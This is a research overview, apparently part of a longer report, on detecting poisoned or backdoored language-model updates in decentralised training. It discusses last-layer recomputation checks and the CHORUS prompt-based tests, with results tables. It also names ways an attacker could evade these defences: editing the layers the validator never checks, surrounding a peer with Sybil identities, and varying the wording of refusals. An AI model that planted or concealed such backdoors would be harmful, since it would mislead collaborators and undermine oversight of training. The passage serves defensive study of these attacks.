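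The researchers fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using batches of 16,384 tokens. They tested backdoors meant to make a model refuse harmless requests or answer dangerous ones. Poisoning about 10% of the examples in a batch made the models refuse 16–56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. The backdoors for dangerous requests were much less effective at that poisoning rate.

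When the trainer claimed to have used clean data, checking the last layer alone was enough to detect 10% poisoning in most of the models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the last layer differed clearly only at 50% poisoning or more, but checking a few more layers made lower levels detectable. The tests didn't go below 10%, and a patient attacker could use far less. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered over a full pretraining run, most batches contain none, so a validator would also have to check one of the few batches that contain any.

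Seddik and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. They set the limit $\epsilon$ from the differences between honest repetitions, so the validator effectively chooses the rate. Even if 99% of honest differences stayed below the limit, about one honest step in 100 would fail the check, which is too many for a network that takes a peer's stake after one failure.

The trainer and the validator must also have identical hardware, which can't be guaranteed in an open network. The method doesn't suit LoRA, which normally leaves the last layer unchanged. The method works best when the validator checks each step separately. If the validator repeats several steps in a row, its earlier layers stay frozen while the trainer's keep changing, so their results increasingly differ even when the trainer is honest.

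The researchers tested one way of cheating the check, in which the trainer reported one step but secretly ran up to three more on poisoned data. This was easy to detect because the difference in weights was more than three times as large with three hidden steps as with a single poisoned step. They didn't test an attacker who adjusted the poison to stay below the limit.

They also didn't test an attacker who trains the last layers honestly and edits the earlier ones directly. The validator never compares the earlier layers, and it accepts the edited weights as the starting point for the next step, so this attacker should pass. The concern is realistic because Ersoy and colleagues planted their backdoor by changing only the second quarter of a model. A validator could occasionally repeat a step for all the layers, but it would then lose the time saved.

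### Testing a neighbour's model with prompts

When the participants' data is private, nobody can repeat their work. Biswas and colleagues published a defence for this situation, CHORUS, in September 2026. In their experiments, 16 participants used LoRA, and each exchanged its adapter (the small set of trained weights) with three neighbours in every round. Before averaging a neighbour's adapter into its own, a participant tests how the neighbour's adapter behaves when prompted.

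The first test relies on the finding that a model with a refusal backdoor is unusually quick to imitate refusals. The participant picks an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", and writes a prompt with three example requests, one of which contains the word and is answered with a refusal. The participant then adds a new request containing the word. If the adapter refuses more than 25% of 30 such requests, the participant votes to reject it. All the participants who received the same adapter share their results, and the majority decides. They don't need to know the attacker's real trigger, and even "the" worked as a test word, though less well.

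The other test looks for a sentence that the adapter has memorised. The participants prompt it without showing any refusals, collect phrases that keep turning up in its refusals, and measure how much more likely each phrase becomes if it appears as an example in the prompt. A clean model normally assigns the attacker's sentence a low probability, which rises sharply when the prompt contains it. A backdoored model already gives it a high probability, so the example makes little difference. If $\Delta$ is the average increase in log-probability per token, the participant calculates

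$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{neighbour}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}}$$

and rejects the neighbour's adapter if $r$ is below 0.1 for any of the phrases. In one case, the increase was 1.07 for the participant's own adapter and −0.08 for the attacker's, so $r$ was −0.07. In the tests with Llama-2 on the Alpaca dataset, the ratio was never above 0.024 for attackers or below 0.110 for honest participants. The limit of 0.1 is therefore very close to the lowest honest value, and a different model or dataset might require a new one.

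The researchers compared CHORUS with AlignIns, which rejects adapters whose direction or signs differ from those of the others. Each result is an average over three runs, and the attack success rates are for the attacker's direct neighbours.

| Model and dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AlignIns | Attack success, CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected, CHORUS |
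|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected every adapter that the attacker sent. The remaining 2.2% refusal rate is close to a clean model's rate on the same requests, so it probably doesn't reflect a surviving backdoor. AlignIns also stopped the attack in most runs, but it rejected more than a third of the honest adapters. It rejects the adapters that differ most from the rest, and some honest adapters will always differ when participants have different data. A participant that CHORUS rejects repeatedly is excluded, but its neighbours test it again every ten rounds in case they were wrong.

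In the Llama-2 runs on Alpaca, each of the two CHORUS tests missed 8–10% of the attacker's adapters when used alone, but together they missed none. The imitation test works from the first round but gets weaker as the backdoor becomes established, because an example in the prompt then has less influence. The memorisation test needs a few rounds to collect phrases.

CHORUS made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, mostly because each participant has to generate so much text to find the memorised phrases. The additional messages came to about 400 bytes per adapter, compared with around 80 MB for the adapter itself. The extra computation may be acceptable for a few hospitals that can't share their records, but it would be harder to justify in an open network where each peer receives dozens of updates per round.

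The method also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so a participant with three neighbours can have only one attacker among them. The researchers tested up to three attackers among the 16 participants, placed so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour, and CHORUS rejected all the attackers' adapters. An attacker with enough Sybil identities could surround a participant and outvote the others on the imitation test. This wouldn't work on the memorisation test, because participants share only the phrases and do the measurements themselves.

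One experiment included an attacker who knew which words its neighbours used for the imitation test and trained its adapter to pass. The adapter failed at first, and the neighbours excluded the attacker in round 5. When they tested the adapter again in round 15, it refused at most 17% of the requests and would have passed the imitation test, but it still failed the memorisation test. Biswas and colleagues ran this experiment only once, with one model, and the attacker didn't try to evade the memorisation test. An attacker who trained the backdoor with many differently worded refusals might leave no single sentence for that test to find.

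CHORUS detects only refusals, which it recognises from a list of 18 phrases such as "I cannot". A backdoor that inserts insecure code wouldn't produce any of these phrases. The memorisation idea might extend to other fixed sentences, but insecure code can take a different form for every request.

Poison in shared data would also weaken the memorisation test, because each participant uses its own adapter as the clean reference. If everyone has trained on the same poisoned examples, the reference has learned the attacker's sentence too, and CHORUS discards it as a common phrase. The imitation test doesn't need a clean reference and might still detect the poison, but it would then reject the honest neighbours as well.
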